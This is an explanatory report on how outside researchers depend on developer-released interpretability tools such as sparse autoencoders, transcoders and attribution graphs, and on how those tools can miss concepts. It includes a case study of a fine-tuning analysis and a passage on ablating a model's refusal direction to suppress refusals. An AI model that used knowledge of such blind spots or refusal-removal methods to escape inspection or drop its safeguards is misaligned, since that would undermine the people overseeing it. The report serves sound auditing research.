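# Outside AI safety research that relies on interpretability tools released by AI developers

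## The released tools and why outside researchers use them

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from the computation inside it, not only from its input and output text. Much of the interpretability work by academics, independent researchers and non-profit groups relies on tools that AI developers built and released. A developer here is a company that trains the language models being studied, such as Google, Anthropic or Alibaba. Outside reviewers are people not employed by the developer who assess a model or a safety claim about it. They might want to find out whether a model has learned a fact that never appears in its answers, or whether its written reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer.

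Such a reviewer needs an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and a way to turn the numbers inside it into something a person can interpret. Since 2024 several developers have supplied both. Their tools have made a good deal of outside research possible, but the developers have already chosen which models the tools cover, which points inside those models they apply to, and what text was used to build them.

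### What each tool takes in and returns

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each step, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, and the list passed from one layer to the next has 4,096 numbers, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026). A five-token prompt therefore produces 180 of these lists, or about 737,000 numbers.

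In practice, a single neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, is active for many unrelated concepts, so its value alone does not show which of them is present. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains that this is why early interpretability researchers could not match each neuron to one concept, as they had hoped. However, an activation combines only a few concepts at any one time, which helps researchers separate them. A model may be able to detect millions of concepts, but in DeepMind's example, relativity matters to a question about Einstein and hardly ever to a passage about omelettes.

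A sparse autoencoder (SAE) exploits that fact. It is a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few directions chosen out of thousands or more. In simplified notation, the definition that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) give in *Gemma Scope*, the technical paper behind DeepMind's release, has two steps:

`f(x) = σ(W₁x + b₁)`

`x̂ = W₂f(x) + b₂`

Here x is the activation, f(x) is a much longer list made up almost entirely of zeros, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The W and b terms are learned numbers, and σ is a function that sets weak values to zero. Each column of W₂ is one learned direction, or latent, and the full set of latents is a feature dictionary. Training rewards an accurate copy of x and penalises using many latents at once. Lieberum and colleagues chose the word "latent" to distinguish the learned direction from the concept it is supposed to represent,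 since a latent may not match a concept the model uses.

The prompt "The capital of France is" can illustrate all the tools, with invented outputs that show only the form of a result. A researcher runs the prompt through the model, copies the activation at the word "is" from a middle layer, and feeds it to the SAE for that layer. One of the Qwen-Scope SAEs for Qwen3-8B would return 50 active latents out of roughly 64,000, each with a strength, such as 9.2 for latent 20,417 and 4.0 for latent 311. It would also return its reconstruction of the activation, which differs somewhat from the original. A latent's number doesn't show what the latent represents, so someone has to collect the texts on which latent 20,417 is most active and look for a pattern. Researchers usually have another language model do this and write a short description, called a feature label. If most of the texts are about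 France, the label will probably be "France".

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, while a transcoder helps researchers describe how the model got from one point to the next. Each layer of a standard language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. *Gemma Scope 2*, a technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), defines a transcoder as a tool that takes the MLP's input and estimates its output, again using a few active latents. For the France prompt, one such latent might be active when the incoming activation carries both "capital city" and "France", and its contribution to the output might push the model towards "Paris". A cross-layer transcoder does the same for many layers together, which helps when the model spreads one computation over several of them.

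An attribution graph combines these pieces into a diagram of estimated influences for one prompt. The software library *circuit-tracer* produces such graphs from the whole prompt, a model, and a set of transcoders trained for that model. According to the library's page on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, a graph contains the input tokens, the active latents, the candidate next tokens, and "error nodes" that stand for whatever the transcoders did not reproduce. In the example, arrows might run from the token "France" to a France latent, from "capital" to a latent for capital cities, and from both latents to the output "Paris". The user can then set a latent to a different value and see whether the answer changes.

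The full diagram is usually too large to inspect, so the library prunes it before displaying it. By default, it keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the cumulative influence and the arrows that account for 98%.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in prose rather than as numbered latents. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe it as a pair of language models. An "activation verbalizer" turns an activation into text, and an "activation reconstructor" turns the text back into an activation, which is scored by comparing it with the original. Given the activation at "is", the verbalizer might produce a paragraph saying that the sentence is a factual statement about France and that the name of a city comes next. The two NLAs that Anthropic trained for public use tend to write three paragraphs, the first two on the wider context and the last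 on the token itself. This output is by far the easiest to read, but it is also easy to over-trust. Lin and Chanin warn at the top of their announcement that NLAs can confabulate, meaning that they can produce wrong explanations.

### The releases from 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024 for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer and sublayer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, and on three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. They counted more than 400 SAEs in the main release, or over 2,000 with all the variants, and more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. Earlier SAE work had mostly dealt with very small models or a single layer of a larger one, and some of the most prominent examples used proprietary models whose internals outsiders could not access. The SAE weights have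 a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse them with credit. The Gemma 2 models have a separate, custom licence, so anyone using the SAEs must also accept Google's terms for the model.

The paper also briefly mentions one suite of transcoders for the smallest Gemma 2 model. When Anthropic released its circuit-tracing library on 29 May 2025, it used these DeepMind transcoders to produce the graphs for Gemma, as Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) acknowledges. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote the library with two mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, and the four described it that November in *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). At launch Anthropic demonstrated it on Gemma-2-2b and on Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. The PyPI page now also lists Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters, OpenAI's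 GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 up to 27 billion. None of these models is Anthropic's, so outsiders can apply Anthropic's method only to models that other companies have released openly. Anthropic says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025 and covers the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, again under CC-BY-4.0. DeepMind released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of every model size, with versions for both the pretrained and chat-tuned models. The chat versions are important for safety work because refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) mainly involve chat behaviour. Cross-layer transcoders exist only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), calls the package the largest open-source release of interpretability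 tools by an AI lab, to the company's knowledge.

In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen Team published Qwen-Scope, 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with a dictionary at every layer. The paper presents the SAEs largely as aids to building models: steering outputs, comparing benchmarks, producing training data and correcting faults during later training. Auditing is among the aims, but most of the demonstrations are of things a developer would want to do. In the same month Anthropic released its NLAs for two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and a library for training new NLAs.

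Anthropic released the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It takes an activation and returns a ranked list of words, which the company's researchers interpret as concepts that are active in the model but that it has not written down. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the lens, gives the example of a Qwen model that has to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing any intermediate steps, and "spiders" ranks first on the lens's list.

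Each model needs its own lens, and within days the site offered lenses for 36 models, the largest of them Llama 70B. The ready-made lenses on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, are under the permissive MIT licence. An outside user who made lenses for five more models notes in *jspace lenses*, also on Hugging Face, that Anthropic's reference code is under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, but that lens files derived from Gemma fall under the Gemma terms of use. Users of a permissively licensed tool must therefore still follow the model's terms.

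### Neuronpedia and SAELens

Most people encounter these tools through infrastructure that no AI developer owns, such as Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for browsing and experimenting with the insides of models. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia, which says it holds more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data and lets users search across 50 million latents and other directions. Visitors can type in a sentence, see which latents are active, read their labels, strengthen or suppress one of them and generate an attribution graph, all without installing anything. Neuronpedia made its code public in March 2025, according to its newsletter, *The Residual Stream*.

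SAELens is a programming library for training, loading and analysing SAEs. David Chanin maintains it with help from community contributors. It lets researchers load SAEs from different builders in the same way, so someone who has learned to work with Gemma Scope does not have to start again with Qwen-Scope.

The releases are useful in large part because of this shared layer. Anthropic's repository for *headvis*, a viewer for the attention parts of a model, contains a single batch of code and a notice that Anthropic doesn't maintain it or accept contributions. On Neuronpedia, the same tool covers more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. DeepMind's researchers said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that they had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though they still hoped the suite would serve the community. Outsiders can go on using a tool after its developer loses interest,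 and people like Chanin and Hanna then keep the software working.

Neuronpedia also lets outsiders publish their own work beside the developers'. Its catalogue includes dictionaries from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, the non-profit EleutherAI, the start-up Goodfire and several individuals. Users can upload attribution graphs made with different software, and the site shows examples from Goodfire and EleutherAI.

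Neuronpedia is only partly separate from the developers. Anthropic helps fund it, alongside philanthropic bodies such as Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund. McDougall and colleagues thank its staff for building demonstrations and teaching material for Gemma Scope 2. Developer releases fill most of the "featured" places on its front page, so a newcomer who arrives there will most likely begin with a tool that a developer made. None of this suggests that Neuronpedia suppresses anything.

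### The cost of a full suite

Lieberum and colleagues write in their abstract that the high cost of training a comprehensive suite of SAEs limits research outside industry. Other interpretability methods are much cheaper. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect one chosen property. An SAE has to learn tens of thousands of directions or more from billions of activations, and a suite requires training SAEs at every layer.

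For the first Gemma Scope, DeepMind used about 15% as much computation as it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding one part of that model's training. According to the technical paper, this was also over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which it compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia, and the finished SAEs contain hundreds of billions of parameters. For Gemma Scope 2, it stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release a year and a half earlier, and trained over 1 trillion parameters.

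Training the dictionaries takes far more storage than the finished dictionaries do, because DeepMind wanted to train many of them on the same activations with different settings. Eight billion tokens' worth of activations from one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days typically costs no more than a tenth as much as generating it again. A group without petabytes of disk can generate activations during training, but it then has to rerun the model each time it changes a setting. Tools that span several layers are even harder to train. McDougall and colleagues write that the number of parameters in the basic design grows with the square of the number of layers. This helps explain why DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models.

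Using the trained dictionaries costs almost nothing. The main circuit-tracer tutorial runs on a free graphics processor with 15 gigabytes of memory in Colab, Google's online notebook service. In an afternoon, a student can study a dictionary that their department could not have afforded to train. DeepMind says the first Gemma Scope enabled research on hallucination, identifying secret information stored in a model, and training safer models. This is the developer's own account, but the work it cites is published and open to inspection.

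Outside researchers can also train their own SAEs. Adam Karvonen, an independent contributor, trained them for four Qwen 3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Chanin has trained many for other model families. Karvonen's SAEs in Neuronpedia's May 2026 update cover only one middle layer of each model, whereas Qwen-Scope covers all 64 layers of its largest dense model. An individual can train an SAE for one layer, but a researcher who wants to follow a computation from the first layer to the last will usually need tools that a developer or another well-funded group has already built.

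Outside researchers use released tools partly because of the cost of training their own, but also because they lack the developers' data. DeepMind trained the first Gemma Scope mostly on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's training data, and the Qwen Team used samples of its in-house training data. An outside group would have to substitute other text, even with unlimited computing power.

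### What a shared tool leaves out

Every release has limited coverage. Gemma Scope has dictionaries for Gemma 2 27B only at layers 10, 22 and 34. Someone who browses Qwen3.5-27B through the dictionary that Neuronpedia added in May 2026 sees only layer 31 of 64, unless they download the rest. The documentation lists what each release covers, so researchers can see these gaps.

Some flaws in SAEs are harder to see than others. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and they ask how much this matters in practice. The user sees a list of active latents with sensible labels, but nothing to indicate what is missing. The DeepMind team recommends one width and one range of settings as suitable for most people. This is helpful advice, but if most people follow it, ten separate studies may all use the same few dictionaries and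 overlook the same features.

Released tools may determine what researchers are able to notice, even when the tools are free, open and useful. This is only a possibility so far, and it has to be weighed against how little outsiders could examine in models of this size before 2024. But it is the reason to ask how much of any finding based on these tools reflects the model and how much reflects the tool.

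## Listing what a study took from a developer

Most studies combine a developer's tools with parts from elsewhere, so a reviewer has to check whether each part came from the developer. The simplest way is to write an inventory with one row per component. Nine rows cover most work with feature dictionaries: the model, the dictionary, the dictionary's training data, the feature labels, the software, the hosting, the recommended settings, the test data, and the research question.

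In each row, the reviewer records who made the component, whether the result would change if the component were wrong, and whether the researcher has an affordable substitute. A study merely uses a component if a fault in it would not change the result, relies on it if a fault would, and depends on it if the researcher also has no affordable substitute. Dependence matters most because the researcher can't check the result by swapping in another component.

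### What goes in a row

A row needs more than a name, because "Gemma Scope" covers hundreds of dictionaries and the two suites are easy to mix up. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the small model GPT-2, proposes Gemma Scope as a next step but wrongly describes it as covering Gemma 2 in five sizes, which are the sizes of Gemma 3. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) is a better example. It gives the exact revision of each model and SAE, and a supplement adds SHA-256 digests, which are fingerprints computed from the files that let readers tell if a file is later replaced.

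The row for training data should include what the builder left out. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), both Gemma Scope suites exclude the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. Llama Scope, which the OpenMOSS team built for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, excludes them too. Qwen-Scope filters out unusually large activations without a stated threshold, so an outsider can't reproduce the filter or tell exactly which activations it removed.

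Software is easy to forget because it usually works. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) describes a problem with version 6.44.2 of SAELens, which did not automatically apply two settings in Llama Scope's files, a threshold below which a latent counts as inactive and a figure for rescaling activations. Without these steps, the latents' values were meaningless, so the researchers wrote their own loading code. Someone who missed the problem might have blamed the dictionary for the bad values or published them.

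The substitute column is more useful if it includes the computing resources a replacement would need. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) used increasingly wide Gemma Scope dictionaries to estimate how many directions in a layer affect the model's output. The measurement stops at about 1 million latents, the width of the largest dictionary that DeepMind released for Gemma 2. The paper estimates that doubling that width would take about 63 gigabytes of memory and 24 to 48 hours on an A100, a high-end graphics processor. A laboratory with its own processors could do that work, so its use of DeepMind's dictionaries is reliance, but for a student without any processors it may well be dependence.

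### One study, row by row

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, May 2026) is a good test case because it uses Gemma Scope 2 throughout and describes its choices clearly. It examines what changes inside a model during supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. Chopra, an independent researcher, made four copies of Gemma 3 1B and trained each on a different task: judging how two sentences relate logically, solving math problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools in a fixed format.

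Chopra compared the activations before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity stayed at 0.96 or above, so by this measure the training hardly changed the activations. But after Chopra passed the same activations through DeepMind's SAEs, the similarity of the resulting latents fell as low as 0.557, for the sentence task at layer 22.

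To find out which latents had changed, Chopra subtracted the old activations from the new ones and extracted the main directions of change. The next step was to move the original activations a typical distance along each direction:

`h̃ = h + (σᵢ / √N) vᵢ`

Here h is an original activation, vᵢ is one direction of change, N is the number of tokens, and σᵢ is larger for directions that account for more of the change. A latent "flips" if this nudge switches it on or off. For each direction that caused unusually many flips, Chopra looked up Neuronpedia's labels for the ten latents that flipped most often and the ten that best matched the direction. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the labels into seven categories, including code, safety and "collateral" (unrelated to the task).

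| Component | What Chopra used | Would a fault change the result? | Substitute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 1B, chat version (Google) | Yes | Another open-weight model with a dictionary, for claims about fine-tuning in general | Reliance |
| Feature dictionary | Gemma Scope 2, layers 7, 13 and 22 (Google DeepMind) | Yes, for every claim about latents | Perhaps a narrower community dictionary | Dependence for the detailed claims |
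| Dictionary's training data | Text like Gemma 3's own training data, plus chats (Google DeepMind) | Probably | Open text, but only by training a new dictionary | Dependence |
| Feature labels | Neuronpedia's labels, sorted by GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | Yes, for the categories | Labelling about 300 latents again | Reliance |
| Software | Chopra's public code; the paper names no SAE library | Yes | Another loader | Reliance |
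| Hosting | Hugging Face and Neuronpedia | No, if the files are intact | Local copies | Use |
| Recommended settings | 262k latents, medium sparsity | Yes | Other released settings, free of charge | Reliance |
| Test data | Four public datasets, none from Google | Yes | Many other datasets | Reliance |
| Research question | Chopra's own, close to one that DeepMind suggested | It would change what the study looked for | Any other question | Use |

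The comparison of raw activations uses only the model, so it would hold even if every dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 were faulty. The rest of the paper depends on the dictionaries. Chopra correctly argues that since the SAEs stay fixed, any change in the latents must reflect a real change in the model, but this doesn't establish how large that change is. Because SAEs zero out weak values, a small shift in an activation can switch a latent off. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies this kind of instability in the set of active latents, and it includes Gemma Scope 2 for all five sizes of Gemma 3.

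Chopra's dependence on the developer's dictionaries has to be judged claim by claim, because another dictionary might support some of the results but not others. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) lists community-built SAEs, under Chanin's username, for a 1-billion-parameter model with the same activation size as Gemma 3 1B. A reviewer would first need to confirm that Chanin trained them on the right version of the model. These SAEs have about 33,000 latents per layer, against 262,000 in the dictionaries behind Chopra's main results. This might be enough to repeat the overall comparison, since Chopra found the same divergence with 16k, 65k and 262k latents. It would not be enough to check the detailed categories, because their shares change with the number of latents. For the tool-calling model at layer 22, the "collateral" share falls from 42.5% with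 16k latents to 12% with 262k.

The SAEs' training data is partly open. Google DeepMind first trained them on closed text similar to Gemma 3's own training data, then adapted them to the chat models using prompts from two public datasets and replies it generated with Gemma. Chopra's averages run over every token position, so a reviewer should ask whether they include the start tokens that were excluded from the SAEs' training.

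The labels are a weak point. Chopra reports that code latents made up 40% of those disrupted at layer 22 in the sentence task, which involves no programming. That group had only ten latents, so 40% means four labels, and one mistaken label would move the figure by ten points. The 262k dictionaries yield at most 300 lookups across the whole paper, so one person could check the labels against the underlying texts in a few days.

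Some of the weaknesses come from Chopra's own choices rather than from Google. Chopra's most striking claim is that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly affects early layers, with 30 flipped latents at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But Chopra counted exactly ten latents for each flagged direction, so these totals reflect three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. On the paper's other measure, the similarity of latents, the safety-trained model changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as the other three models did. An inventory of only outside components would leave this out, so a row for the researcher's own cut-offs is worth adding.

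Chopra acknowledges the main dependence in the paper's limitations section, writing that the work covers one suite and one model size, and that the quality, granularity and layer coverage of the available SAEs constrain the method.

### How common is reliance?

There seems to be no systematic count of outside studies that rely on developers' interpretability tools. Citation counts are a poor substitute because they include papers that mention a suite without using it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* mentions Gemma Scope only as future work. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares its own SAEs, trained on public text for Qwen3 chat models, with Gemma Scope 2.

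Download counts are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face does not track downloads for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 landing page, which holds no weights. Even a complete count would exclude people who browse the latents on Neuronpedia, and an automated job that fetched the same file a hundred times would add a hundred downloads.

The total is also hard to determine. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) tried to use keyword searches to measure the growth of "mechanistic interpretability", a common name for this kind of research. Searching for the plain term brought in papers on mechanistic explanations in medicine, while narrower searches missed relevant work that doesn't use the term.

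Two surveys come closer, but neither records who supplied the tools. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers to see how capable the studied models were. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% still used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although much better open-weight models were available. The researchers suspect that engineering and infrastructure are part of the reason. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) coded 140 mechanistic papers on how models handle syntax and found more than 80 methods, most often probes and tests of behaviour. Neither requires a feature dictionary, so researchers studying syntax, at least, have plenty of other ways to work.

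Individual papers show how a study relies on released tools, but not how common such reliance is. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tests whether the written reasoning of five models is faithful, and pairs each model with a suite of ready-made dictionaries (Gemma Scope, Qwen-Scope or Llama Scope). *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) covers seven models. It uses Gemma Scope 2 for the three Gemma models, and for the other four it uses dictionaries made by people outside the organizations that trained those models.

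### How defaults and priorities spread

For most purposes other than circuit tracing, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries with 262k latents and a medium L0 (an average of 30 to 60 latents active at once). Following this advice limits users to four layers of each model, because DeepMind trained the full range of settings only at those layers. The other layers have SAEs with small and large L0 values but no medium ones. In Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, the four are layers 7, 13, 17 and 22.

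*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, uses the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model partly because it was one of the most modern with official SAEs. It selects its layers from the four that had a 65k dictionary with medium L0, dropping the last of them after preliminary tests. Chopra's three layers all come from DeepMind's subset, as do all the Gemma layers in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. The same is true of *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), on multiple-choice questions, and *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), on medical advice. If something important happens only at layer 10 of the 1-billion-parameter model, none of these five studies would find it.

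The advice on width seems to have had less effect. The clinical study used 16k dictionaries. So did the main analyses in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), both with a small L0. The example code on Google DeepMind's model card for the 4-billion-parameter chat model uses these same settings, although the card recommends wider dictionaries and a medium L0. The example also loads layer 12, which is not one of that model's four subset layers. The match may be a coincidence, since narrow dictionaries take less compute to run. Still, a reviewer should check what the sample code loads as well as what the documentation recommends.

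One could reply that nobody has to follow a developer's recommendations and that they save newcomers from errors. The second point is hard to dispute. For the chat version of Gemma 3 1B alone, DeepMind's table lists roughly 150 combinations of layer, width and L0 for one type of SAE, and a beginner has no good way to choose among them. DeepMind has tested the SAEs and knows which ones tend to work.

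Some studies also explain or test their choice of dictionary. *SLAM* (2026), which presents a method for marking model-generated text, rejects the "canonical" Gemma Scope dictionaries at six layers of Gemma 2 9B because their L0 exceeds 100, and uses sparser ones. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* covers every layer, then repeats its analysis on the largest model with other widths and L0 values and finds the same pattern. Chopra tried three widths and preferred the widest because it usually produced the fewest "collateral" latents at layer 22. That result matches DeepMind's advice and gave Chopra independent evidence for it.

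So the recommendations do little to constrain researchers who know what they want. DeepMind's choice of what to train constrains them more, because they can't select a medium L0 at layer 10 if that dictionary doesn't exist. The practical remedy is to record the reason for each setting. A good reason is that the researchers tried three settings and the result held. If only one was available, saying so is at least honest.

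Recommendations probably carry more weight in teaching. ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research, already used the 2024 Gemma Scope models, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says in a footnote that the course's material would move to the new suite. A well-documented dictionary is a sensible choice for practice, but students may go on to use it in their first project without ever having compared it with another. Students also build tools for other people. Zach Goldfine created software for replicating interpretability papers while working through ARENA's curriculum, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. His first attempt was a replication of an Anthropic paper, using six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

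Developers can also influence which questions outsiders ask. The Gemma Scope 2 technical paper ends with a list of open problems, which it says reflects how the team's views on SAEs, and on interpretability more broadly, changed over the past year. After its own disappointing results with SAEs, the team now favours tracing large circuits and debugging strange behaviour. These priorities are reasonable, but they come from one team. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) offers a list for the whole field, with contributors from Anthropic, DeepMind, several universities and independent organisations. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of DeepMind worked on both papers, so the two lists aren't fully independent, but no single employer controlled the second.

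DeepMind's list leaves room for criticism. Its section headed "Red-teaming SAEs" covers whether SAEs beat simple baselines on practical tasks and how robust claims about their interpretability are. Another item, on what fine-tuning does to a model's internals and whether SAEs can detect its traces, is very close to Chopra's question. Chopra may have got the question elsewhere, since the item cites a 2024 paper on the subject and researchers were therefore studying it before the list came out. Nobody seems to have compared what outsiders studied before and after a developer published such a list, and without that comparison, a match between one study and one item is weak evidence of influence.

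## Testing a feature dictionary before relying on it

Almost every finding in Chopra's study would change if the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries were faulty, and most research on latents depends on its dictionaries in the same way. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so a researcher can't check a dictionary against one. But a dictionary's training objective and training text give a fair idea of what it is likely to miss, and four checks help a researcher tell whether a finding comes from the model or from the dictionary.

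### What the training objective rewards

The assumptions behind an SAE are easier to see with its reconstruction written as a sum over latents, followed by the loss that training tries to minimise:

`x̂ = b₂ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ`

`loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀`

Each d is a latent's direction, and each f is that latent's strength on the current token. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is λ times the number of active latents.

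The sum in the first line assumes that each concept is a direction, so it can vary in strength but always points the same way. If a model stores something in another form, such as a position on a curve, an SAE can only approximate it with several latents. The penalty λ assumes that few concepts are active at once. The squared error assumes that a concept's importance equals its share of the variance, which is how much of the difference between activations it accounts for.

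An example with invented numbers shows the effect the last assumption can have. Google DeepMind rescales activations before training so that their average squared length is 1. Suppose λ is 0.02, and that giving some concept its own latent would remove 0.015 of squared error whenever the concept is present. Using the latent would add 0.02 to the loss and remove 0.015, so the SAE gets a lower loss without it. This holds even if the concept determines whether the model refuses a request, because the loss does not include the model's behaviour. If the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, the latent reduces squared error by the square of the concept's strength, so the concept gets a latent only if its strength is above √0.02, or about a seventh of the length of a typical activation.

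Gemma Scope 2 departs from this basic recipe in several ways. DeepMind replaced the fixed price with a quadratic penalty around a target number of active latents, L*:

`λ (2/L*) (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²`

An extra active latent is now penalized when the SAE is over its target, and it lowers the loss when the SAE is under it. With a target of 50, the concept in the example might get a latent after all, but it would compete with the other concepts on the same tokens for roughly 50 places, which still tend to go to whatever reduces the error most.

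DeepMind also added a penalty for latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why in a March 2025 research update from DeepMind's interpretability team. Limiting the number of active latents controls only their average frequency, so a few can be active almost constantly if the others are rare enough. These frequent latents often seem uninterpretable. With an aggressive version of the penalty, DeepMind eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. This probably makes the dictionary easier to read, but if the model has a concept that common, such as "this text is in English", the SAE has to split it among several latents or drop it.

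A third change is Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls. The SAE has to reconstruct the activation using only its first group of latents, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. This encourages the first group to learn general concepts. It also reduces feature absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead. Smith and colleagues credited Matryoshka training with substantial progress on this problem.

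None of these changes makes the training objective account for the model's behaviour. However, DeepMind gave a few dictionaries a short additional stage of training that also penalises changes in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. These dictionaries are worth considering if a reviewer has a choice, but the penalty is averaged over the training text, so a concept that affects the model's predictions only in rare situations still has little influence on training.

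An SAE can fail to learn a concept simply because it is rare. Suppose an SAE is trained on 4 billion tokens. A concept found on 1 token in 10 million would appear 400 times, while one found on 1 token in 1,000 would appear 4 million times. If learning either concept removed the same amount of error per appearance, learning the common one would remove 10,000 times as much error in total.

A feature dictionary may also miss a rare concept if its builder stores too few different activations, because training on them repeatedly can't add a concept that none of them contains. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) studies how many different activations an SAE needs if it can see each one many times. If samples were independent, a concept found on a fraction p of tokens would be absent from a set of U stored activations with probability (1 − p)^U. This is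 an approximation, since the samples are not quite independent.

Koriagin and colleagues found that a 16,000-latent dictionary reached nearly the best reconstruction score with 20 million different activations, each used about 64 times over 1.28 billion training tokens. With 20 million activations, the formula gives the 1-in-10-million concept about a 14% chance of never appearing, and its absence would hardly change the reconstruction score. Reusing activations saves storage, which helps groups without a developer's budget, but a group that looks for rare behaviour should be wary of it.

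### What the training text leaves out

How often a concept appears depends on the text the builder chose. DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on pretraining text, then trained those for the chat models on conversations whose prompts came from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chats with AI assistants. Unless DeepMind notes otherwise, its published evaluations also use pretraining text. The reconstruction scores come from 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens.

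Much current safety work concerns agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. An agent's transcript can contain commands, error messages, file contents and the model's notes to itself. The pretraining text probably contains some code and logs, but both sets of prompts date from 2023 and come from conversations. A concept such as "this tool's output contradicts the user's instructions" might be central to a transcript but very rare in the SAE's training data. DeepMind's scores on pretraining text don't show whether the dictionary works well on agent transcripts, so a reviewer has to measure that directly.

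The choice of training text can matter a great deal. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, by Kissane and colleagues, provides direct evidence from two SAEs trained on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained with the same settings on 400 million tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a collection made up largely of web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

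They then tested how well each SAE captured the "refusal direction". To find this direction, a researcher averages the model's activations on harmful instructions and subtracts the average for harmless ones. Removing the direction makes the model much less likely to refuse. Refusal is therefore one of the few safety-relevant cases in which researchers already know a direction that an SAE should find.

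It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE. Two of the chat SAE's top three latents were active just before refusals, and the third was active at the end of harmless instructions. The web-text SAE's top three included one for the ends of the assistant's replies and one common in text about chemistry. Its closest match to refusal seemed to be a broader latent for references to harm, active on words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues also removed each SAE's best latent from the model and then gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat SAE's latent suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself, while removing the web-text SAE's latent was less effective.

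This problem would have been hard to detect from the usual quality scores. On chat data, the web-text SAE explained 75.4% of the variance and the chat SAE explained 81.2%. A reviewer who saw only the web-text SAE's score might have considered that SAE adequate, searched it for a refusal latent, and concluded that the model had no clear representation of refusal.

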